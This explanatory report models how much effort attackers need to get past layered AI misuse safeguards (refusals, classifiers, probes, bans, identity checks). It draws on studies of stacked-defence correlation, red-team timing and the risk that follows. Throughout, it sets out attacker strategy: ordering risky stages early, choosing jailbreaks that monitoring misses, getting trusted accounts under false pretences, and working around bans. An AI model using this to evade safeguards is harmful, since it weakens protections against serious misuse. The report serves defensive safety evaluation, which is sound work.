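The time needed varies widely around the average. One attacker in eight gets through at the first attempt and needs only 30 hours. About half finish within 100 hours, and about 9% need more than 300. The spread can be much wider if the length of the task is uncertain. According to *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018), very long totals can then be so common that the average is infinite, even if the length of the task and the time until a failure both have finite averages. A task that happens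 to be long is likely to fail before it is complete, and the next attempt is just as long. A few tests would estimate such an average poorly.

The best-known illustration of restarts is a parable about two watchmakers. Simon (1962) uses it in *The Architecture of Complexity* to explain why complex systems tend to consist of smaller stable parts. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. When the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and then combines the groups, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. Simon calculates that, with a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

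That figure is wrong by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996) credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the mistake and gives a corrected calculation in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT. The calculation uses the restart formula with the same effort and probability for every step. Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps per watch and Hora 1,174, a ratio of 1,973. Both men do the same kind of work and face the same interruptions, and almost all of the difference comes from how much work they lose at each interruption.

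The effort a ban adds depends on how much work the attacker has to repeat. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, an OpenAI statement reposted by The AI Brief, OpenAI may disable a user's account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones. Suppose that in the invented example the 20 hours of account work give the attacker a set of accounts with a 50% chance of lasting until the model has answered all the questions. If a ban destroys only the accounts, the attacker needs two sets on average, and the online barriers take 40 + 20/0.5 = 80 hours. If staff also study the banned user's conversations and repair the weakness, the attacker has to find a new jailbreak each time, and the barriers take (40 + 20)/0.5 = 120 hours. The open-weight model, at 90 hours, is then the quicker source of knowledge.

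Late failures waste more work than early ones. Suppose an attack has three 10-hour stages, and only one of them can fail, with a probability of 50%. If the risky stage comes first, the expected total is 40 hours. If it comes last, each failure wastes 30 hours of work and the expected total is 60 hours.

An attacker who can choose the order should therefore attempt quick stages with a high chance of failure early. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) describes a rule that several researchers found independently in the 1960s for checking whether all the parts of a machine work. The tester divides the cost of checking each part by its chance of failure and starts with the part that has the lowest result. The same rule applies when an attacker must restart after a failure, because each attempt, like the machine check, ends at the first failure. Suppose one stage takes 10 hours and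 fails half the time, while another takes 30 hours and fails 20% of the time. The rule gives 20 for the first and 150 for the second. Starting with the 10-hour stage gives an expected total of 62.5 hours, compared with 95 hours in the reverse order. A service can prevent the attacker from choosing the order, for instance by checking a user's identity before allowing any access to the model.

After some failures, the attacker doesn't have to start over. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, model attackers who switch between routes as their attempts succeed or fail, in a system that locks them out of a barrier after a certain number of failures. In one example, the attacker can take a safe route that needs 2.5 units of time, or spend 1 unit on a preliminary step that opens up 20 options. Each option takes 0.1 units, has a 10%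 chance of success and allows only one attempt. The attacker doesn't have to repeat the preliminary step when an option fails, so they can try the options in turn, with an 88% chance that at least one works.

An analyst might draw this as 20 separate routes, each with its own copy of the preliminary step. If nothing failed, the copies would not matter, because the attacker would use only one route. When options can fail, the analyst counts the preliminary step again for each new one and concludes that the safe route is best. Tan and colleagues give each success a score that falls as the attack takes longer. An attacker who follows the analyst's advice scores 0.0821, while one who takes the preliminary step once and then works through the options scores 0.1769. The mistake therefore makes the system look safer than it is.

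### Finding out which barrier blocked an attempt

The restart calculation assumes the attacker notices a failure as soon as it happens. But if several barriers check the same attempt, the attacker may learn only that it failed.

Suppose a lock has three dials, each with ten positions. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries. If the burglar can tell only whether the lock opens, they may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Simon gives a larger example, a safe with ten dials of a hundred positions each, which takes an average of 500 tries to open with clicks and 50 billion billion without them.

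Testers who examine one barrier while the others are switched off are like a burglar whose lock clicks when each dial is right, because they learn something about that barrier from every result. Their figures add up to the equivalent of 30 tries, but an attacker on the live service may be much closer to 1,000. In an intermediate case, where one dial clicks and the other two give a sign only when both are right, the burglar needs at most 10 + 100 = 110 tries.

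These numbers are extremes because they are calculated for a burglar who tries settings blindly. Simon warns that the safe example may exaggerate the benefit of clicks, since every combination in it is equally likely. An attacker with some idea of which inputs are promising needs fewer tries, with or without clicks.

Information can save effort even if the attacker never repeats a step. In an example from *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, an attacker wants to disable at least one of a system's two components. Attacking a component takes 10 units of effort and works only if that component has also failed by accident, which has a probability of 50%. An attacker who can't see the failures has to attack both components, using 20 units, to have a 75% chance of success. An attacker who can see them attacks one failed component, or does nothing if neither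 has failed. The chance of success is still 75%, but the average effort is 7.5 units.

A calculation that fixes the attacker's steps in advance leaves out the attacker's ability to adapt. Kordy and colleagues describe models with a "fully-adaptive" attacker, who chooses each step after seeing the results of the previous ones and skips any that are no longer needed.

A lack of clicks doesn't always push the total above the sum, because two barriers may tend to let through the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact chance that one input passes two barriers:

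p1 × p2 + r × √( p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2) )

Here p1 and p2 are the chances of passing each barrier, and r is the correlation between passing one and passing the other. r is 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if inputs that pass one barrier are less likely than others to pass the second. Suppose an attacker makes a series of independent attempts, and p1 and p2 are both 10%.

| Correlation r | Chance of passing both barriers | Average number of tries |
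|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

An attacker who could beat the two barriers separately would need 10 tries for each, or 20 in total. When the barriers judge each attempt together, the same attacker may need 1,000 tries or only 10, depending on how the barriers' judgments are correlated. Teams that test the barriers separately on different inputs can't measure this correlation, because it depends on how both barriers judge the same input.

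### Barriers that affect each other

The formula for two barriers also assumes that both receive the same input. In a real service, safeguards often run one after another, and some alter the input. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of one that changes the user's prompt slightly or adds text in front of it. The next safeguard then receives a different prompt from the one its testers used. They conclude that results for single safeguards don't predict the result for the assembled system in either direction.

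Getting past one barrier can make the next one harder. Suppose the quickest jailbreak in the invented example takes 40 hours to find but produces odd-looking conversations that monitoring easily picks up. Keeping usable accounts then takes 50 hours instead of 20, for a total of 90. A less conspicuous jailbreak might take 55 hours to find but leave the account work at 20, for a total of 75. The attacker would choose the less conspicuous one, but testers who looked only at the model safeguards would report that the 40-hour jailbreak takes the least effort.

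A barrier can also make the help an attacker gets less useful. If a jailbreak works only with vague or indirect questions, the answers may be less specific or contain more mistakes. Suppose this adds 40 hours to the offline work. The route through the hosted model then takes 40 + 20 + 240 = 300 hours, so the open-weight route, at 290 hours, now takes the least effort. A tester who stopped the clock at the first harmful answer would miss the extra hours, because they come later, in work done away from the service.

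Passing one barrier can also make another easier to pass, sometimes by design. When OpenAI announced its model Astra, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that trusted users in a programme called Daybreak will eventually be able to use the model for work it refuses to do for others. Such arrangements let security professionals do legitimate work, but they also make the model's safeguards weaker for some accounts than for others.

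Suppose, with invented numbers that don't describe Daybreak, that an attacker needs 20 hours to keep an ordinary account and 120 hours to beat the safeguards from it, for a total of 140. Getting a trusted account under false pretences takes 70 hours, but beating the safeguards from that account takes only 5, for a total of 75. An analyst who tested the safeguards on an ordinary account and the vetting separately would get figures of 120 and 70. Their sum is 190, and even the larger figure alone is well above the 75 hours the attacker needs. When barriers interact like this, the total can fall outside the range between the larger figure and the sum, and the only reliable figure comes from testing the barriers together.

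### What an analyst needs to know about the service

A list of safeguards doesn't show how to combine the efforts needed to beat them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company protects its models against cyber misuse with refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and "offline detection and threat disruption", meaning measures that work outside the live conversation. Even if an analyst knew how many hours an attacker would need to beat each one, the total would still depend on how they work together. The analyst can learn most of what matters from the service's documentation, its behaviour towards users and the testers' records.

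| What to find out | What it means for the total effort |
|---|---|
| Is there a way to reach the goal without meeting the barrier? | The total is no higher than the cost of that route |
| Did the testers of different barriers do some of the same work? | Count the common hours once |
| Does a method work from other people's accounts, and for how long? | Later attackers pay less than the first, until a repair |
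| What does a user lose after a ban or a repair? | Count the lost work again for every expected failure |
| Can a blocked user tell which barrier was responsible? | If not, the total may be far above the sum |
| Do the safeguards or the quality of the answers depend on how the user got past an earlier barrier? | Test the barriers together |

The testers' records are most useful if they show how the testers spent their time. If the log separates the hours spent learning about the service, finding a jailbreak and setting up accounts, readers can see how much of the work another team repeated and how much would still be useful after a ban, which they can't tell from a single total of 40 hours.

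The timing of a response also affects how much effort an attacker needs. A refusal appears at once, so the attacker loses only one attempt and knows which question caused it. A ban that follows a review days later may come after many more hours of work, and the attacker may not know which conversation led to it. Late, unexplained bans therefore make attackers start again without knowing what to change. They also harm legitimate users who are banned by mistake and can't tell what triggered the ban.

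Several of these effects can occur together. In the example of shared work, the attacker needed 45 hours: 15 to learn how the service reacts, 25 for the jailbreak and 5 for the accounts. Suppose again that a set of accounts has a 50% chance of lasting long enough. If a ban destroys only the accounts, the attacker needs 15 + 25 + 5/0.5 = 50 hours on average. If a repair also makes the jailbreak useless, the average is 15 + (25 + 5)/0.5 = 75 hours. If the developer changes the service so much that the attacker also has to relearn how it reacts, the average is 45/0.5 = 90 hours. In all three cases, testers who examined the barriers separately, without any bans, would have reported 40 hours for the jailbreak and 20 for the accounts. The analyst has to know what a banned user can still use with a new account to choose between the three totals.

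## What have tests of stacked AI safeguards found?

People usually argue for stacking safeguards by multiplying their miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of those requests get past both, and a third such layer cuts that to 0.1%. Independence means that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who recommend stacking usually infer independence from how different the safeguards look, without measuring it. When researchers measured it in 2026, most combinations did worse than the multiplication predicts.

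### When layers make the same mistakes

Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula for the chance of passing two barriers is the definition of correlation with its terms rearranged, so it holds for any two layers that judge the same inputs. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of attacks get past both layers, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. The second layer therefore stops only 45% of the attacks that the first one misses, instead of 90%.

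Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two layers similar to those in this example. The layers are two Claude models that judge an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. On 560 actions that should be blocked, each model missed 10.5%. Both models missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

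Pairing a judge with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules worked better. On their own the rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of these judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang also converts each stack into the number of equally strong independent layers that would let through the same share. If a judge's decision to refer an action to a human counts as a miss, any two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four judges in the study to 1.65. The rules plus one judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

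These results don't show that rules are a safe choice. The sample was too small to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set drawn from fields they weren't written for. Even if the two layers fail independently, a layer that weak lets through about half of the harmful actions the other misses. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

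A layer's score on its own can also be a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when they were used alone. In a stack with three judges, the pack caught nothing new because the judges already caught every additional action it stopped.

### Three ways to measure a stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards under attack, using two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. An automated search, given information about which safeguards were in place, looked for a prompt that would get each request past them. They ran each search three times, so most of their breach rates are based on 300 attempts. An attempt counted as a breach if an automated grader judged the model's answer harmful.

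The seven safeguards were:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies requests and answers
- two probes, which classify a request from the protected model's internal activity
- two filters that look for unusual text
- an instruction that primes the model to refuse
- a voting method, which gives the model several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority of its responses

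With no safeguards on Vicuna, the main test model, the search succeeded on 74% of behaviours. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and the voting method alone reduced it to 65%. With each of the other five safeguards, the rate was between 72% and 75%, too close to 74% to show any protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then separate three quantities that earlier discussions of stacking had tended to run together.

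| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately, with its own prompts | Whether the same harmful behaviours are within reach past each one |
| Shared inputs | Give every safeguard the same prompts | Whether the safeguards miss the same prompts |
| Whole-stack breaches | Attack the assembled stack | What an attacker can achieve against the real arrangement |

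Suppose prompt A gets a behaviour past one safeguard and prompt B gets it past another, but each safeguard would catch the other prompt. The two safeguards share a vulnerable behaviour but no missed input. An attacker who faces both may still find a prompt C that beats them together, which nobody looked for when testing them separately. Or no such prompt may exist, or the first safeguard may alter C so that it no longer works. Shared vulnerable behaviours, shared missed inputs and attack success against the combined safeguards therefore have to be measured separately.

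### Easy behaviours and idle safeguards

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately, the same behaviours tended to get past all of them. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of a common weakness, because two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that level by more than the measurement error.

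Most of the correlation comes from the behaviours themselves, because some are much easier to get out of the model than others. In an invented example, two safeguards each fail on 90% of attempts at the easier half of the behaviours and 10% of attempts at the harder half, and they fail independently within each half. Each safeguard then fails on 50% of attempts overall. Both fail on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attempts in the easier half and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% in the harder half, which averages to 41%. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give 25%. The correlation between their failures is 0.64, even though the safeguards share no flaw.

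For the real safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that difficulty explains 71% of the association by one method and 83% by another. On Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, the first method gives only 34%, so the share depends on the model. Because these correlations mostly reflect the model and the list of behaviours, a developer can't use them to decide which safeguards to combine.

The test with shared inputs had a different problem, which was that four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from one of the three rounds of attacks on Vicuna and gave all of them to every safeguard. One filter and one probe blocked none, the other filter blocked 7, and the other probe blocked 30, while the guard model blocked 786. The two that blocked none had a correlation of 1 with each other, but only because both passed along whatever the unprotected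 model produced.

A low correlation can also make two safeguards look nearly independent when they aren't. In the separate attacks, the guard model failed 3% of the time and one of the filters failed 72% of the time. At those rates, the correlation between them can't go above about 0.11, even if every attack that beats the guard model also beats the filter. The measured correlation was 0.11. The formula then gives a joint failure rate of 3%, so the filter adds nothing to the guard model.

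### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how a stack would perform by counting the behaviours that got past every layer when the layers were tested separately. They then attacked the assembled stack. The table shows the share of behaviours that got through on Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted from single layers | Best single layer | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
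| Two probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Probe and refusal instruction | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Text filter and voting method | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, so the second layer added no measurable protection. The six-layer stack did somewhat better than its best layer, with breaches on 57.3% of behaviours compared with 64.7%. That is an improvement of 7.4 percentage points, whereas the prediction based on the single-layer tests was 17.4 points, or a breach rate of 47.3%. Multiplying the six individual breach rates, as people usually do when arguing for stacking, would have given a predicted rate of only about 14%.

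With all seven layers, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded, compared with 9 of 300 with the guard model alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped. On Llama-2, none of the 300 attempts on the full stack succeeded. Without the guard model, the stack let through 6.3% of attempts, more than the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% that its best single layer let through alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. Their prediction counts a behaviour as breached only if several separate attacks all succeeded, and the attack doesn't succeed on exactly the same behaviours each time. Two runs against the unprotected model, with a breach rate of 74% each and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67% of behaviours. That is roughly the prediction for the two filters and for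 the two probes, which blocked almost nothing. An attacker on the assembled stack needs only one run to succeed, so the prediction would be too low for these pairs even if the layers never affected each other.

In either case, a developer who combines single-layer results this way will overestimate how much protection the stack gives. An attacker can also defeat the layers one at a time, and Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work that beat a pipeline of safeguards this way.

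### What stacking costs ordinary users

The evidence that layers affect each other is much clearer for harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of them without any safeguards. Between them, the seven single-layer set-ups refused 60. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. The result was the same in all three repetitions, so chance in the attack can't explain it.

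The likely cause is that two of the layers change the model's input. The refusal instruction alters the context in which the model processes a request, and the voting method replaces the request with several altered copies. Used together, they can make the model refuse requests that it would not refuse with either layer alone.

The guard model alone would have refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers raised that to 83 without measurably reducing breaches. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a separate set chosen to test for excessive refusals. Both sets consist of unusually awkward requests, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a stack like this would still be hard to sell.

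### A different attack changes the ranking

Based on the results so far, a developer might keep the guard model and drop the other safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second kind of attack, in which another language model wrote the prompts and revised them after reading the replies. This attack used a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first search.

| Safeguard | Breached by first attack | Breached by second attack |
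|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Voting method | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% |

The second attack did worse against the unprotected model, as expected with so few tries, but it got past the guard model about six times as often as the first attack had. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of these attempts failed. However, 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model gave little protection against this attacker. The refusal instruction, which had been useless against the first attack, had the lowest breach rate against the second.

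A developer doesn't know which attack will come, and a layer that adds nothing against one attack may be the only layer that works against another. This is a better argument for stacking than the multiplication. The full stack's low breach rate was measured against the first attack, so it doesn't show how well the seven layers would have done against the second.

### Commercial systems

The closest result from a developer is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where Anthropic's researchers combined a probe with a separate classifier. They averaged the two scores, so a high score from one could outweigh a low score from the other. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination let through fewer harmful answers than either part alone. It also did better than a pair of classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the classifier.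 This fits Yang's finding that layers of different kinds work better together.

The researchers chose the weights for the average using the same exchanges on which they measured the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well. A bigger concern is that recorded exchanges can't show how attackers would adapt to a new safeguard. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the search had prepared against it on Vicuna.

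Anthropic had live red-teamers attack the production version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a complete system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older design. That is encouraging, but one weakness is too few to estimate a rate from. The classifiers had also changed along with the way they were combined, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from layering.

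OpenAI's published figures for its model Astra cover one layer, the model itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations test the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in production. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past the classifiers. If the classifiers missed 10% of harmful requests (an invented figure), the share that got past both layers could be from zero to 8.5%, and it would be 0.85% if the layers were independent.

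Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the card's section on jailbreaks gives a figure for the whole stack, and Anthropic's paper doesn't report live attacks on each layer of the production system separately. None of them includes a comparison like Alotaibi and Ahmed's, in which the same attackers tried each layer alone and then the whole stack. Developers may have run such tests privately.

### Why a breach rate can't be turned into hours

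Alotaibi and Ahmed's percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. Their two models have about 7 billion parameters each and are three years old, and the study covers only single-message attacks. The true breach rates may also be somewhat higher, because a human annotator who checked 618 of the more difficult answers judged 494 of them harmful, while the automated grader labeled 402 harmful. Grading errors of that size couldn't account for the difference between 3% and 74%, but they matter when comparing safeguards that are a few points apart.

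Even perfectly accurate breach rates would not give the effort estimates needed for an attack tree. Dividing the time an attempt takes by its chance of success gives the average effort only if every new attempt has the same chance. In that case, an attacker making 10-hour attempts with a 50% chance of success would need 20 hours on average. But a breach rate across behaviours is the share of different goals that an attack reached within a fixed budget. Suppose half the behaviours can always be elicited after 10 hours and the other half never can. The breach rate is again 50%, but an attacker needs 10 hours for any behaviour in the first half and will never succeed with one in the second, so the 20-hour estimate is wrong for both.

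Alotaibi and Ahmed's data are closer to this case than to repeated coin tosses. In their statistical model for Vicuna, the choice of behaviour accounts for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds. A stack that halves the breach rate may therefore double the work for some attackers, stop others completely and make no difference to the rest. To estimate effort, testers would have to record how long each behaviour took to breach and how long they spent on those they failed to breach.

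## How are model safeguards and account controls measured in one unit of effort?

To measure safeguards in hours instead of percentages, testers have to time their work on jailbreaks and also estimate how much time losing an account adds. Clymer and colleagues propose a method for a hypothetical developer in which one red team works on the model safeguards, another works on the account controls, and the developer adds their times together. The developer then calculates how much this delay reduces the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds. The method builds on principles for testing safeguards from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models and employs several of the paper's authors.

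### Timing the red team

Before the test, subject experts write a set of requests that someone pursuing the harmful project would need answered. The set covers every stage of the project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. If the real requests are too dangerous to show testers, the developer can use milder substitutes, as long as it trains the model to refuse those just as firmly. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.

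A red team then tries to get answers. Testers can reword a request, break it into parts and start with whichever one looks easiest. They submit the useful parts of the model's replies, which are graded from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Testers see the score and can try again at most once every five minutes. Some are contractors, who get a wage plus a bonus for good results. Others take part in a bug bounty, a public competition that pays only for successes. None should own shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the attackers fail and the company can release its model.

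The developer draws a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester has completed after any given time. The shape of the curve matters as well as its end point. Suppose two testers each take 15 days to complete 100 requests. Anna finds a new jailbreak for every request and makes steady progress. Ben completes none for 14 days, then finds a universal jailbreak and completes all 100 in a day. An attacker who needs 20 answers would have them after 3 days with Anna's approach, but would need more than 14 with Ben's.

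Repairs to the safeguards complicate Ben's result. A real attacker with a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers a day, because other parts of the project also take time, and the jailbreak may have stopped working by the next morning. A tester has no other work and could complete the set of requests before the daily update. The developer in the paper therefore updates the test system every 24 hours or after three completed requests, whichever comes first. Its experts think a novice could use at most three answers in a day.

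Finally, the developer combines the curves into a distribution, E(r), of the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. This involves extrapolating beyond the time the testers had, which Clymer and colleagues consider difficult. They recommend that the red team keep working for as long as the model is in use.

### Adding the cost of bans

The system doesn't ban red team testers during the main test. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, so they still have a reason to avoid attention. Repeated bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make their results vary more. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the more general reason that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical.

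A separate red team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get back into the service after a ban, which means getting past its identity checks. The testers can't break the law, so experts estimate how much time an attacker could save by doing so. The developer needs to repeat this test only when it changes its identity checks.

If J(r) is the time spent on jailbreaks for r requests, n(r) the number of bans along the way and b the time each ban costs, then

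E(r) = J(r) + b × n(r)

In an invented example, counted in working days, a novice with unrestricted access to the model would make 100 requests at 10 a day, which takes 10 days. The main red team spends 15 days getting past the safeguards for those 100 requests and would have lost its account 20 times. The other team finds that getting back in after a ban takes half a day. The bans therefore add 20 × 0.5 = 10 days, and E(100) is 15 + 10 = 25 days.

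Clymer and colleagues connect this delay to the attacker's chance of success with one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with unrestricted access, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. p_pre(t) is the novice's chance of success after t days with an unprotected model, and p_post(t) is the chance with the protected one. With r = 100 and Q = 10, the equation becomes p_post(35) = p_pre(10). If a novice would have had a 2% chance of success after 10 days with the unprotected model, they now need 35 days to reach 2%.

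In this model, safeguards only slow the attacker down. Someone with unlimited patience would end up with the same chance of success as before.

### When a separate ban test gives the wrong total

Multiplying the effort of replacing one banned account by 20 gives the correct total for 20 bans only if every replacement takes the same effort. Suppose an attacker needs five days to find a reliable source of accounts, after which each new account takes a tenth of a day. A team that replaced a single account would report about 5 days per ban, or 100 days for 20 bans, but the correct total is 5 + 20 × 0.1 = 7 days.

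Multiplying the time for the first return by the number of returns can also underestimate the total effort. The paper's identity checks are meant to make a banned user look suspicious when they try to return. If the first return takes half a day and each later one takes a tenth of a day longer than the last, 20 returns take 29 days, not 10. A ban team should therefore replace accounts many times and report how the effort changes.

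The half day also covers only getting back onto the service. In the main test, testers who would have lost their accounts continue with the same conversations and the same jailbreak, whereas a real ban can force an attacker to repeat earlier work. If each ban also added half a day of repeated work on the jailbreak, the total in the invented case would rise from 35 days to 45. But if the attacker spends most of the half day waiting for approval of a new account, they can work offline in the meantime, and 35 days is too high.

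The order of the tests also matters because testers consider the penalty when choosing their methods. In the invented case, suppose they could also have used a quieter method that takes 25 days and leads to only 4 bans.

| Cost of a ban | Quick method: 15 days, 20 bans | Quiet method: 25 days, 4 bans |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 25 days | 27 days |
| 2 days | 55 days | 33 days |

If testers assume that a ban sets an attacker back half a day, they use the quick method. If the ban team later finds that the delay is actually 2 days, the developer will calculate 15 + 20 × 2 = 55 days, although an attacker could switch to the quiet method and need only 33. Running the ban test first avoids this mistake.

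Some effects of a ban can't be measured in hours. The hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the police, and an arrest ends an attempt however much time the attacker had left. The fear of arrest may also stop people from starting. Clymer and colleagues assume that the AI assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so their estimate leaves out this deterrence.

### From delay to risk

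Whether a delay of 25 days prevents much harm depends on how long attackers are willing to continue. Experts estimate this as a distribution, f_T(t), over the time people invest in an attempt. They also estimate the number of attempts per year, a, and the average damage from a success, D. The expected damage per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral is an average. For each length of time, it multiplies the share of attempts that last that long by their chance of success, and it adds up the results. The developer calculates R with p_post for the protected model and with p_none, the chance of success without any AI assistant. The difference between the two is the uplift, the additional damage caused by the assistant. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for the risk without AI. That must be a slip, because the paper defines p_none for this purpose.)

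The table below continues the invented case, under the assumption that evasion takes the same time for every request. A day's progress with the unprotected model therefore always takes 3.5 days with the protected one.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |
| 35 days | 30% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
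| 70 days | 10% | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 1.1% |

The last column follows from the equation. An attacker who spends 70 days on the safeguarded model gets as far as one would in 20 days with the unprotected model, which gives a 5% chance of success. Spending 20 days is equivalent to less than 6 days with the unprotected model. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, so the chance is zero.

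But that zero can't be right, because the attacker could ignore the assistant and still have a 0.5% chance of success. The equation doesn't allow for this, so the analyst has to take the higher of the two chances. Using 0.5% instead of 0% raises the average for the protected model to 1.4% and the uplift from 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. At ten attempts a year, that means one additional success every 20 years rather than one every 50.

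After the correction, all the uplift comes from the 40% of attempts that last 35 days or more. If the experts had put 30% of attempts in the 70-day group and only 40% in the 20-day group, the uplift would have been 0.9 points. The result therefore depends heavily on the experts' guesses about attackers' patience, which no red team can test.

Differences between attackers also matter. Suppose evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes half of the attackers 5 days and the other half 45, which keeps the average at 25. With 35 days to spend, the quick half get as far as they would in 23 days with the unprotected model, which gives them a chance of success of more than 5%. The slow half have no chance of succeeding with the assistant's help. The average chance is therefore above 2.5%, compared with 2% if everyone took 25 days. A developer should calculate the chance of success for each point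 in the distribution of E(r) and then average the chances, because using the average delay in the equation ignores how much more likely the quick attackers are to succeed.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions, such as that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. In the invented case, an attacker might make only the 50 most useful requests, which takes 17.5 days, and spend 8 days working out the rest alone. The total would be 25.5 days, not 35, so the assumption would understate the risk.

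They call the whole calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model. They also warn that evaluations that are too pessimistic could raise false alarms and burden AI companies for no reason.

### If the safeguards suddenly fail

A universal jailbreak could appear at any time after release, when far more people are looking for one than any red team employs. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with a program that starts attempts at random times, picks a day on which the jailbreak becomes available, and from then on treats the model as if it had no safeguards. Attackers already at work keep their progress.

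In the invented case, an attacker who has spent 35 days has made as much progress as someone with the unprotected model would make in 10. If the jailbreak appears on day 35, the attacker reaches a 5% chance of success on day 45. With working safeguards, that would have taken until day 70.

Because even an attacker with a jailbreak needs weeks to finish, the total risk rises gradually. In the paper's example, it takes three months to pass the limit the developer has set. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the model within one month of learning that the risk is heading towards this limit, and in this example that is soon enough.

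That margin depends on how quickly the developer finds out. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before anyone reports it, a further month's delay takes the developer past the three months. In the simulation, the jailbreak also attracts no additional attackers, though news of an easy method might well attract some. Restricting access also doesn't take back the answers people already have.

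Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say their approach doesn't suit harm that takes only a few requests. If someone with a jailbreak can do serious damage within days, a developer can't rely on responding afterwards.

### How long jailbreaks have taken

Published timings cover only the jailbreak part of E(r). The best known come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compares two unnamed models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

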